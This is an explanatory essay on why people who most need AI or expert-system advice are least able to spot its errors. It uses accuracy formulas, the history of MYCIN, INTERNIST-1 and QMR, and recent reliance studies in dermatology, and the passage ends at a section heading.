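# Advice whose errors only experts can detect: how decision support stayed useful, and what follows for AI assistants

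## What is the paradox, and when does it hold?

Decision support is software that gives a person information or a recommendation about a particular case and leaves the decision to that person. In medicine it began in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that reasoned from specialists' knowledge, usually written down as rules. *Clinical decision support system RHINA*, a paper on a later program for sinus disease, lists several early ones (MYCIN for bacterial infections, INTERNIST-1 for internal medicine, PUFF for lung disease) and reports that their quality depended much more on the knowledge in them than on the mechanism for using it. Such software is now usually called clinical decision support, and *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes it as commonly running inside electronic medical records. Large language models (LLMs),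 AI models that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language, have since brought the same sort of advice to anyone with a phone, on law and money as well as medicine.

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic and an infectious-disease specialist in a city hospital each see a patient with newly diagnosed HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. They enter the case into the same program, and both get the recommendation to start HIV drugs today. That is good advice for most people with a new HIV diagnosis, but it is dangerous for this patient. Patients with cryptococcal meningitis who start HIV drugs in the first weeks die more often, so guidelines advise treating the fungus first and waiting four to six weeks. The specialist sees the mistake at once, but the nurse misses it because the recommendation fits the general rule. *Black Box Warning*,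 an article on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, gives this error as an example of what to expect when clinicians defer to such programs.

The specialist hardly needed the program, though, while the nurse did. The paradox is that the less a person knows about a case, the more a correct recommendation helps them and the less likely they are to catch an incorrect one. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) explains that "a check requires the knowledge to make it."

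Real examples of the paradox tend to come from people who already knew the answer. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a test by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, which asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place the return electrode of an electrosurgical device over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. Someone who asked because they did not know would have had no reason to doubt the reply. Outside medicine, *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for instance by asking several models. Most did not mention checking at all, though some of those people may have checked without saying so. The article describes the same paradox when it concludes that the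 work of checking falls on "those least equipped to bear it".

Automation bias, a related problem, means following a machine's advice, or missing what the machine missed, despite evidence one could have used. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides it into errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came). In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. A specialist who approves the HIV recommendation without checking it at the end of a long shift has automation bias, but the nurse doesn't, because the nurse had no contrary evidence to neglect. More vigilance might save the specialist's patient but would do little for the nurse's.

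Studies that compare novices with experts mostly fit the paradox. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with an AI assistant. Novices used it to learn, while experts used it as a sanity check and more often recognised and ignored its false statements. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on tutoring decisions. The novices followed the AI more, which raised their overall accuracy but also led them into its mistakes, while the tutors sometimes rejected correct advice. However, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) grouped participants by their unaided skill and found no systematic difference in how well the stronger and weaker ones used advice. It made that comparison within each study, so dermatologists were compared with other dermatologists, and their skills differ much less than those of a specialist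 and a nurse.

### What the advice adds, in numbers

Let *a* be the probability that the advice is right, and *u* the probability that the user is right when working alone. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects, and the false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct advice that they reject. A user who rejects the advice uses their own answer instead.

A case can then end well in three ways. The advice is right and the user accepts it, which has probability a(1 − f). Or the advice is right, the user rejects it and reaches a right answer anyway, with probability afu. Or the advice is wrong, the user rejects it and gets the case right alone, with probability (1 − a)du. The sum is the joint accuracy, *T*:

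T = a(1 − f) + u[af + (1 − a)d]

Berger and colleagues use the same expression, rearranged, but count rejections only among cases where the user's first judgment differed from the advice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a version with f = 0, in which nobody rejects a correct answer.

Suppose an expert working alone is right 88% of the time, and when given advice rejects 95% of wrong advice and 3% of correct advice. The novice in this example is right half the time alone and rejects 10% of both correct and wrong advice, being unable to tell them apart.

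| User | Alone | With advice that is right 90% of the time | With advice that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (d = 0.95, f = 0.03) | 88% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Novice (d = f = 0.10) | 50% | 86% | 41% |
| Novice who accepts everything (d = f = 0) | 50% | 90% | 40% |

With good advice, the novice gains 36 points and the expert gains 10. With bad advice, the novice loses 9 points, while the expert still gains 2. The bad-advice column could describe the same program used on a kind of patient its builders had not thought about, such as people with HIV and a fungal infection of the brain.

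Even perfect detection (d = 1, f = 0) would raise the novice's joint accuracy with the good advice to only 95%, 5 points above accepting everything, because the novice finds the right answer for only half of the errors detected. If the novice instead passed every detected error to the expert, joint accuracy would be 98.8%.

### When the user cannot tell right advice from wrong

Set d and f equal, and call their common value *r*. The formula shrinks to

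T = a(1 − r) + ur

which is a weighted average of the advice's accuracy and the user's. Subtract u, and the gain from having the advice is (1 − r)(a − u). So for a user who cannot discriminate at all, and who accepts at least some of the advice, it helps exactly when a is greater than u.

That condition depends on accuracy across similar patients, so it can be checked even though the nurse cannot judge the recommendation for this one. The nurse needs to know whether the program is right more often than nurses are on such patients, and somebody else can find that out. A hospital or a regulator can run the program on several hundred cases with known answers, do the same with nurses, and publish both accuracy rates. (When such a record is good enough to act on is a separate question.) The program should be compared with the best alternative the nurse has. If the nurse could have telephoned a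 specialist who is right 88% of the time, then u is 0.88 and a program that is right 90% of the time adds very little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reach the same conclusion from decision theory. Their baseline is a rational person who knows how accurate the human and the AI are on average but knows nothing about the individual case. This person does best by always following whichever of the two is more accurate. The common advice that novices should be sceptical therefore looks doubtful. If they can't tell which recommendations to doubt, scepticism raises r and pulls the result towards their own accuracy. In the table, a novice who rejects a random tenth of good advice loses 4 points. Real users lose accuracy this way too. The AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) was right on 75% of trials by design, so participants could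 have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. The acceptance and override rates in two of the interface conditions imply scores of about 62% and 67%.

How often a user accepts advice is therefore separate from how well the acceptances track its correctness, and research has often conflated the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of "appropriate reliance" that requires people to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who complies with a very accurate system gets good results without meeting this definition. Berger and colleagues measure discrimination with an index from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell signals from noise. The index is z(1 − f) − z(1 − d), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The expert in the table scores about 3.5, and both novices score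 zero (as a limiting value for the one who accepts everything).

For users who can discriminate, the condition is more generous. Advice helps when

[a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − f) / (1 − d)] > u / (1 − u)

The left side is the odds that the advice is right, multiplied by how many times more likely the user is to accept correct advice than wrong advice. For the expert that multiplier is 0.97/0.05, or 19.4, and the advice helps whenever it is right more than about 27% of the time. The novice's multiplier is 1, because the novice is equally likely to accept correct and wrong advice.

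In 2009, Charles Friedman proposed a well-known claim in medical computing, the "Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics", which is that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person unassisted. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, widen it to whole health systems and write that the original insight "remains true". The theorem is a reasonable goal for designers, but it is true of a given person and program only when the inequality above holds. The novice with 40% advice is a counterexample.

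### Shared errors

The formula assumes that the user's accuracy, u, is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. This is a strong assumption because some cases are hard for everyone. If the program fails mostly on those, a user who correctly rejects its advice will often give a wrong answer too.

If the expert is still right 88% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the cases where the good program fails, joint accuracy falls from 98.0% to 94.5%. With the 40% program, even a smaller drop in the expert's accuracy on the program's failures makes the advice harmful. An expert who is right on every case that program gets right, and on 80% of the rest, averages 88% alone and 85.6% with the advice. Accepting the advice can only hurt here, because the program is never right where the expert is wrong.

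Overlap of this kind seems to be common. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and rearrest. Where one person and the AI disagreed, they checked the answer of a second person who had not seen the AI's output. The second person was right in 71% of disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% of disputes where it was wrong. The gap is more striking because the first person had been right in every dispute where the AI was wrong, so people could get these cases right.

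The result for users who cannot discriminate still holds. When d equals f, the user's accuracy on the program's good cases and on its bad cases affects the sum only through the overall average, so the condition is still that a exceeds u.

### Costs

So far, every mistake has counted the same and checking has taken no effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, drop both simplifications for a user who either accepts the advice or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right answer scores 1, a mistake loses β, and the effort of solving the case subtracts λ. Comparing the expected value of the two choices shows that the user should accept when the system's confidence in its answer is at least u − λ/(1 + β). For the expert with u = 0.88, suppose λ = 0.2. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, the expert should accept at 78% confidence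 or above. If it loses nine times as much, the threshold rises to 86%. The rule assumes that the system's stated confidence is accurate and, like the formula above, that the user is equally accurate on every case.

Huang and colleagues treat checking as something a worker can do more or less of. In their model the net gain from checking is

(1 − a) × (what a repaired error is worth to the worker, less the cost of redoing the task) × (chance of detecting an error) − (cost of checking)

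The first factor matters most for the paradox. If a program improves from 65% right to 95% right, the errors that checking could catch become seven times rarer, so an hour of checking brings a seventh of the benefit it did. A worker who is poor at spotting errors then gets the best payoff for themselves by not checking at all. In the paper's illustrative setting, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so some workers rationally hand everything over unchecked when the institution would rather they did not. A small difference in ability can also switch a worker's best choice from doing the whole job by hand to delegating all of it. This is a theorem about idealised workers, and it doesn't assume they are lazy or biased.

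Mistakes made on advice may also do more harm than mistakes made without it. A nurse working alone might have hesitated and referred the patient, losing a day, but a nurse given a confident, wrong recommendation starts the drugs. If an error from following advice does *k* times as much harm as an error the user would have made alone, a user who cannot tell good advice from bad benefits only when k(1 − a) is less than 1 − u. For the novice with the 90% program, the advice stops being worth having once its errors are five times as harmful as the novice's own.

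### Easy to check, hard to check, and unknown for now

How far d can rise without u depends on the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

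The paradox mostly goes away when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A nurse who could never have chosen the right drug can still compare the recommended dose with the maximum on the package leaflet. If the novice in the table had the expert's detection and false rejection rates, with u still at 0.50, joint accuracy would be 93% with the good program and 68% with the bad one, both better than working alone. Some difficult reasoning tasks are also easier to check than to solve. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models mark the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the share of steps they marked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right when solving. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more bad steps than good ones.

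The paradox holds in full when checking an answer takes the same skill as finding it. For example, only someone who can read an electrocardiogram can check a program's reading of one. In such cases, d rises and falls with u, and the people with the most to gain from the reading are the least likely to catch a bad one. Much professional advice is like this, including most of what people ask specialists for.

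When the truth appears only later, as with a forecast of how a disease will progress, nobody can check the answer at the time. A specialist can still check whether the forecast is consistent with trial results, but the specialist's ability to judge the outcome itself is closer to a novice's. This is a serious problem, but it is not the paradox, which depends on one user being able to see what another cannot. If the outcomes eventually become known, someone can count them and work out a. Some never do. For example, no one will learn whether a particular patient would have lived on the other drug, so the only way to test that recommendation is to see whether other specialists agree with it.

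The HIV case doesn't fit neatly into any of these. The outcome comes weeks later, but the rule about waiting is in published guidelines, where a nurse could find it in minutes. But the nurse has no sign that there is anything to look up. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay on lay users of AI, Stein similarly distinguishes not knowing what a good answer looks like from not knowing that an error has occurred. The nurse could learn the right answer with a search, but would first have to realize that the advice might be wrong.

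Somebody else can do that part in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do much the same for code. For the clinic, a specialist could write one line of software that displays a warning whenever a patient's record contains both cryptococcal meningitis and a new order for HIV drugs, so the nurse wouldn't need to know the rule.

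## What happened to the first medical expert systems?

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for serious infections, consisted of several hundred rules, each linking a few conditions to a conclusion. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that showed how strongly the conditions counted for or against the conclusion. In an example with invented numbers, one rule gives 0.4 in favour of tuberculous meningitis because the patient has had headaches for a week, and a second gives 0.3 because of the spinal fluid. The program multiplies the second number by the doubt remaining after the first, 1 − 0.4, and adds the result to the first, so the total is 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58.

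MYCIN worked backwards from its goal of deciding which organisms to treat. It found the rules relevant to that decision and asked the user for the facts needed to apply them. In *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a session from June 1978, the user types each reply. The user could also type a command to see the reasoning behind a question or conclusion. To choose drugs, the program looked for a combination that covered every likely organism and suited the patient's age, allergies and kidney function. When the evidence strongly suggested two infections, MYCIN proposed treatment for both, since leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far more dangerous than the drugs. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, point out that it therefore did not have to decide which infection was real.

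INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine, while a program from Leeds dealt only with acute abdominal pain. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles, which took 15 person-years to build. Each profile lists the findings that occur in a disease and gives each finding two numbers. The evoking strength (0 to 5) is how strongly the finding points to the disease, and the frequency (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also has an import (1 to 5), which doesn't depend on the disease and reflects how much the finding needs an explanation in any patient.

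The program turned these numbers into points. For each finding that a disease explained, it added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points as the finding's evoking strength rose from 0 to 5. It subtracted 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points for each expected finding that the patient lacked, depending on the finding's frequency, and 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points for each finding that the disease left unexplained, depending on the finding's import.

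The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis, liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, is enough for a small example. The patient is a 45-year-old man with a normal appetite. The import of his normal appetite is an assumption.

| Finding | INTERNIST-1's number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 26 to 55 | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Male | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Chronic alcoholism | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
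| Fever | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Jaundice | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Tenderness in the right upper abdomen | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Liver enzyme SGOT between 120 and 400 | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| No loss of appetite | frequency 4 | −15 |
| Rubbing sound over the lungs, not in the profile | import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **12** |

A total of 12 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of competing diseases. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. INTERNIST-1 settled on the leading disease when it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If chronic active hepatitis came second here with −5, the gap would be 17, and the program would ask questions chosen to separate the two. A biopsy that found Mallory bodies (clumps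 of protein in liver cells) would add 20 points to the leading disease's score and lower the score of any competitor that could not explain them. Once the program had settled on a disease, it could not revise that conclusion. It set aside the findings the disease explained and started again on the rest.

A physician could redo this sum on paper, but judging whether tenderness deserves a 2 or a 3 takes knowledge of liver disease. Miller and colleagues stress that the numbers were judgments, because the literature seldom had exact figures. The sum also counts largely the same evidence twice, which a layperson would be unlikely to notice. Patients with a certain form of bilirubin in their blood usually have it in their urine too, yet each finding adds 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis.

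### How good was the advice?

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had picked from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received as a tenth prescription. Eight outside specialists then rated the ten prescriptions for each case without knowing who had written them, or that one came from a program.

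The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The faculty members averaged 55.5%, the resident scored 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN's drugs covered the treatable organism in every case, while the student's missed it in three. But the study covered only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by just two ratings out of 80. The specialists also disagreed. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, four of them chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had. The other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

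The study measured MYCIN and the people separately, and the student never saw MYCIN's advice. If the student had seen it but could not tell the good advice from the bad, accepting all of it would have been the best choice, because MYCIN did better than the student. That would have more than doubled the student's score on these cases, while the best faculty member would have gained almost nothing by doing the same.

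Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 along with the pathologists' findings. From 42 cases, they kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. Of the 43 major diagnoses in these cases, INTERNIST-1 found 25, the hospital's clinicians 28, and the experts who discussed the cases at the conferences 35. The researchers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

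Leaving out the other 23 cases was a fair way to test the program's reasoning, but a physician with a new patient cannot know whether to leave that case out. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient had a disease it did not cover, the program could only name a different one or leave the case unresolved, and the physician would have to think of the disease to know that it was missing.

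INTERNIST-1's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to that disturbance, so it needed its own explanation, but the program never looked for one. Someone who did not know which caused which would have thought the low potassium was explained. Experts would not always have caught the program's mistakes either. It made five firm but wrong diagnoses, and in four of those situations the conference experts had also made a wrong diagnosis.

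In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey set out seven things to demonstrate about an advisory program, from a need for it to benefits for patients and value for money. They knew of no medical system that had demonstrated all seven. Most had been tested only on the second, whether the program decides as well as an expert.

The largest of these comparisons, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), came a decade later and tested four commercial programs: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and Quick Medical Reference, the successor to INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and both the experts and the programs produced ranked lists of possible diagnoses. No program beat the others on every measure. The study still tested the programs without the physicians who would use them.

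### What happened when people used it

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested the systems with people using them in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*. (Charles Friedman later proposed the "fundamental theorem".) They recruited 216 people at three academic medical centres, a third of them faculty physicians, a third senior residents and a third fourth-year medical students. Each person worked through nine difficult cases, listing possible diagnoses first alone and then after consulting either Iliad or Quick Medical Reference.

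The correct diagnosis was on the list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. This modest gain is a net figure, since the correct diagnosis was added to the list in 232 consultations (12.0%) but dropped from it in 117 (6.0%). People who started with the correct diagnosis on their list lost it 15% of the time.

Students gained more than residents and faculty, as one would expect from the paradox. Users of Quick Medical Reference improved about twice as much as users of Iliad. However, no control group reviewed the cases a second time without a program, so some of the changes, for better or worse, may have come from thinking again.

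### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

By 1990 the INTERNIST-1 team had given up on the idea of a program that delivers the answer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had been too ambitious about what diagnostic programs should do, and that this was partly why so few physicians had adopted the programs. In the model they criticised, the physician hands over the case and waits for a diagnosis, as if consulting an oracle.

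*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) puts a typical INTERNIST-1 consultation at 60 to 90 minutes. The physician had to translate the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, which eventually grew to 5,000 findings, then type it in and watch the program work through the case. Running the program also required an account on a research computer at Stanford, which only people with federal grant support could get. This style of consultation also wasted the physician's own knowledge, since, as Miller remarks, few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities when they met a difficult case.

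Quick Medical Reference (QMR) kept the knowledge base and changed almost everything else. It ran on a personal computer and answered in seconds or a few minutes. At the simplest level it was an electronic textbook, in which a physician could look up, for example, the diseases that most resemble gout. At the next level it combined a handful of findings. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measurement, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Another function commented on a diagnosis the physician had proposed. The third level still offered a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

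This made mistakes easier to catch, because physicians now asked small questions and could compare the answers with their own view of the case. But it also required more of them. A list of 135 diagnoses is useful to someone who can dismiss most of them at a glance, but would have been little help to the nurse in the rural clinic. QMR avoided part of the paradox by serving people who already knew a good deal of medicine. Even the students in Friedman and colleagues' study were in their last year of medical school.

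Even experienced physicians had to be taught to use QMR. When the team presented it at meetings of the American College of Physicians, they found that an hour's lecture and demonstration was not enough. Physicians had to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them, and the team's tutorial took three half-days. A company later sold QMR, and Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers did not get enough training. By 2010 it was no longer on sale.

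### Why so few physicians used them

About fifteen years after their first review of the field, Szolovits and Pauker called the use of medical AI systems "minuscule". Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use but added that diagnostic systems as a group had become ubiquitous, and that many of them were simple. The failure that needs explaining is therefore mainly that of the large consultation programs.

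Physicians may have refused to act on advice they could not check, as the paradox would suggest. The best evidence for this is a survey of 146 physicians by Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). They rated a program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42 on average, and never making a wrong diagnosis second to last, at −0.45. This makes sense if physicians expected to read the program's reasons and overrule its mistakes. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

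But the survey measured what physicians thought they would want. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the rest came from a sample of physicians linked to Stanford, of whom 41% replied. The physicians' answers suggest that they underrated the practical burden. They ranked "little effort to learn or use" only ninth among the requirements, and of 17 possible bad effects, they thought less efficient use of their time was the least likely.

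MYCIN had the feature they ranked first, but it never entered routine care. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explain that they expected physicians to find it unacceptable for "mundane reasons". A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, often copying laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a session could have taken half an hour or an hour. The builders also doubted that physicians felt they needed help. Studies had found problems with how physicians used antibiotics, but most individual physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices. This is close to the paradox itself, because people who cannot see their own errors have little reason to ask for advice.

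MYCIN's fate is poor evidence that physicians distrusted it, because they never had the chance to turn it down. Its builders had long believed that explanations were crucial to acceptance, but admitted they could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic.

The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, is a better guide. It replaced a form that physicians otherwise filled in by hand, and it took only 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal. It went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. That suggests fit with daily work mattered a great deal, but ONCOCIN's advice was also easier to check than MYCIN's, because its rules came largely from written treatment plans that an oncologist could consult. Szolovits and Pauker likewise thought that perhaps the greatest limitation was the lack of patient data that programs could read directly, which meant clinicians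 had to enter each case by hand, typically in a different vocabulary for every program.

Upkeep was also a burden, but it did more to keep these programs from coming back than to end them. Work on MYCIN ended in 1978, partly because two of the physicians who supplied its knowledge were leaving Stanford and money to extend it was hard to find. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its advice badly out of date. Miller estimates that the knowledge base of INTERNIST-1 and QMR took about 50 person-years of work. Each disease profile required reading 50 to 250 articles over two to four weeks. But the signs of a disease change slowly, so perhaps 1 to 3% of a profile needs revision each year, whereas the best treatment can change within a few years. A program that recommends treatment, as MYCIN did, therefore needs faster upkeep. Its users are badly placed to notice when it falls behind, because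 an outdated recommendation looks just like a current one to anyone who has not kept up with the literature.

The evidence that liability held these systems back is weaker. Shortliffe and Clancey list it among the practical barriers, but the physicians in the 1981 survey leaned slightly towards thinking serious legal and ethical problems were unlikely.

Distrust and inconvenience are hard to separate completely. Szolovits and Pauker thought that QMR and DXplain might produce enough false leads to annoy their users into giving up. A physician who stops for that reason may be tired of checking the leads rather than suspicious of the program. Still, the evidence that physicians stayed away because they could not check the advice is weak. There is better evidence for the practical explanations, especially data entry and poor fit with work. And when Friedman and colleagues removed most of those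 obstacles and had people use a program, the users were not obviously too cautious. In 117 consultations, they started with the right diagnosis on their list and finished without it.

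## Can users tell when the advice is wrong?

Some of the physicians in Friedman and colleagues' study dropped a correct diagnosis after consulting a program, but without a control group nobody could tell how often the program was the cause. Researchers now usually decide in advance when the advice will be wrong. They take cases with known answers, attach correct advice to most and wrong advice to the rest, and don't tell participants which is which. If participants also judge the cases without advice, the researchers can measure how much correct advice raises accuracy and how much wrong advice lowers it. Repeating this with novices and experts shows whether knowledge makes people better at rejecting wrong advice.

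Researchers plant errors because a good adviser makes too few of its own to study. Someone who read 50 cases with a program that is right 98% of the time would see about one error. Most experiments therefore contain far more errors than users would see at work, which makes the average results hard to interpret. Suppose correct advice adds 10 points to people's accuracy and wrong advice takes away 20. If one case in ten comes with wrong advice, participants gain 7 points on average. If half the cases do, participants lose 5. The average mostly reflects the mix that the researchers chose, so the effects of correct and wrong advice need separate figures.

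A high error rate may also change how people behave, though it is hard to say in which direction. Participants who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would after months of good advice. But they may also be less careful than they would be in practice, because their mistakes don't harm any patients. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar problem, in which radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a cancer when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. These experiments can show that wrong advice misleads people and which people it misleads most, but not how many patients it harms.

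### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. In the lay experiment, 623 people with no medical background read a short tutorial and then judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose each participant's images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. That 83% accuracy is close to the 85% the AI scored in testing, so the error rate was fairly realistic.

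Everyone judged each image twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without, and the order varied between people. The researchers also varied what came with the prediction: only a confidence figure, a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a plain-language explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. They gave GPT-4V the AI's prediction, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons behind it rather than for its own diagnosis.

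Lay accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM explanations helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong on half the images and people had reacted the same way, the LLM group would have lost about 4 points.

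For one harmless but irregular mole that the AI had labelled a melanoma, the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign, as participants had just read in the tutorial, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and people need more than a tutorial to judge how much it matters. Participants also had trouble judging the quality of the explanations. Even among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, the LLM's text raised participants' accuracy by about 12 points more than the heat maps did when the AI's prediction was correct.

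Almost all of the overall gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI reduced false alarms but did little to prevent missed melanomas, the error that matters most to people checking their own skin.

Participants scored 75.8%, but would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they lost more by rejecting correct predictions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. The participants who deferred most had scored lowest without help, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest.

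The paradox predicts this, but the comparison is weaker evidence for the paradox than it looks. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they ended up wrong on both of the images that the AI got wrong. A weak participant who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition, and the same two images also counted towards the unaided score. The deferential group still gained about 9 points from the AI in the researchers' statistical model, compared with about 4 for the others.

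### Were the physicians resilient?

The 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average, had a much harder task. They looked at 12 images of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it, a rise of 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors and call their expertise a "cognitive firewall".

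However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If they did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the others, only 11 or 12 of every 100 diagnoses in those cases were right to begin with. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI was misled, but measured accuracy stayed the same. The lay participants started near 70%, so wrong advice could turn far more correct answers into wrong ones. Xu and colleagues note that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

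The physicians also turned down much of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right on roughly 80% of their cases, but they put the right diagnosis first in only 33%. They therefore put the AI's diagnosis first in at most about two-fifths of the cases where it was right. Many seem to have listed it second or third, because the share of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere on the list rose from 16.1% to about 60%. That is a sensible way to hedge, but a physician who is reluctant to put any AI diagnosis first will also appear to resist the wrong ones, whether or not they can tell which are wrong.

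Physicians would have met many more errors if they had used the AI on ordinary patients. In testing, it averaged 47.8% across the four diseases the study focused on, but the researchers picked images for the experiment on which it would do much better.

A fairer test of expertise comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease, so knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered at least as much as being a physician. People who did better on a three-question test of careful thinking, unrelated to medicine, also deferred less.

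Xu suggests in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users the explanation becomes part of the evidence. That may well be true, but this comparison can't establish it, because people avoided the "deferential" label only if they got right at least one case that the AI got wrong, which takes diagnostic skill as well as a willingness to disagree.

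Showing the AI's answer first made little difference to final accuracy in either group, but it seemed to make people more deferential. The deferential share rose by 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who received LLM explanations. With 153 physicians spread over eight versions of the experiment, 19 points is only about four people. Still, the increase suggests that the physicians' resistance depended partly on forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

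### Radiologists who had more to lose

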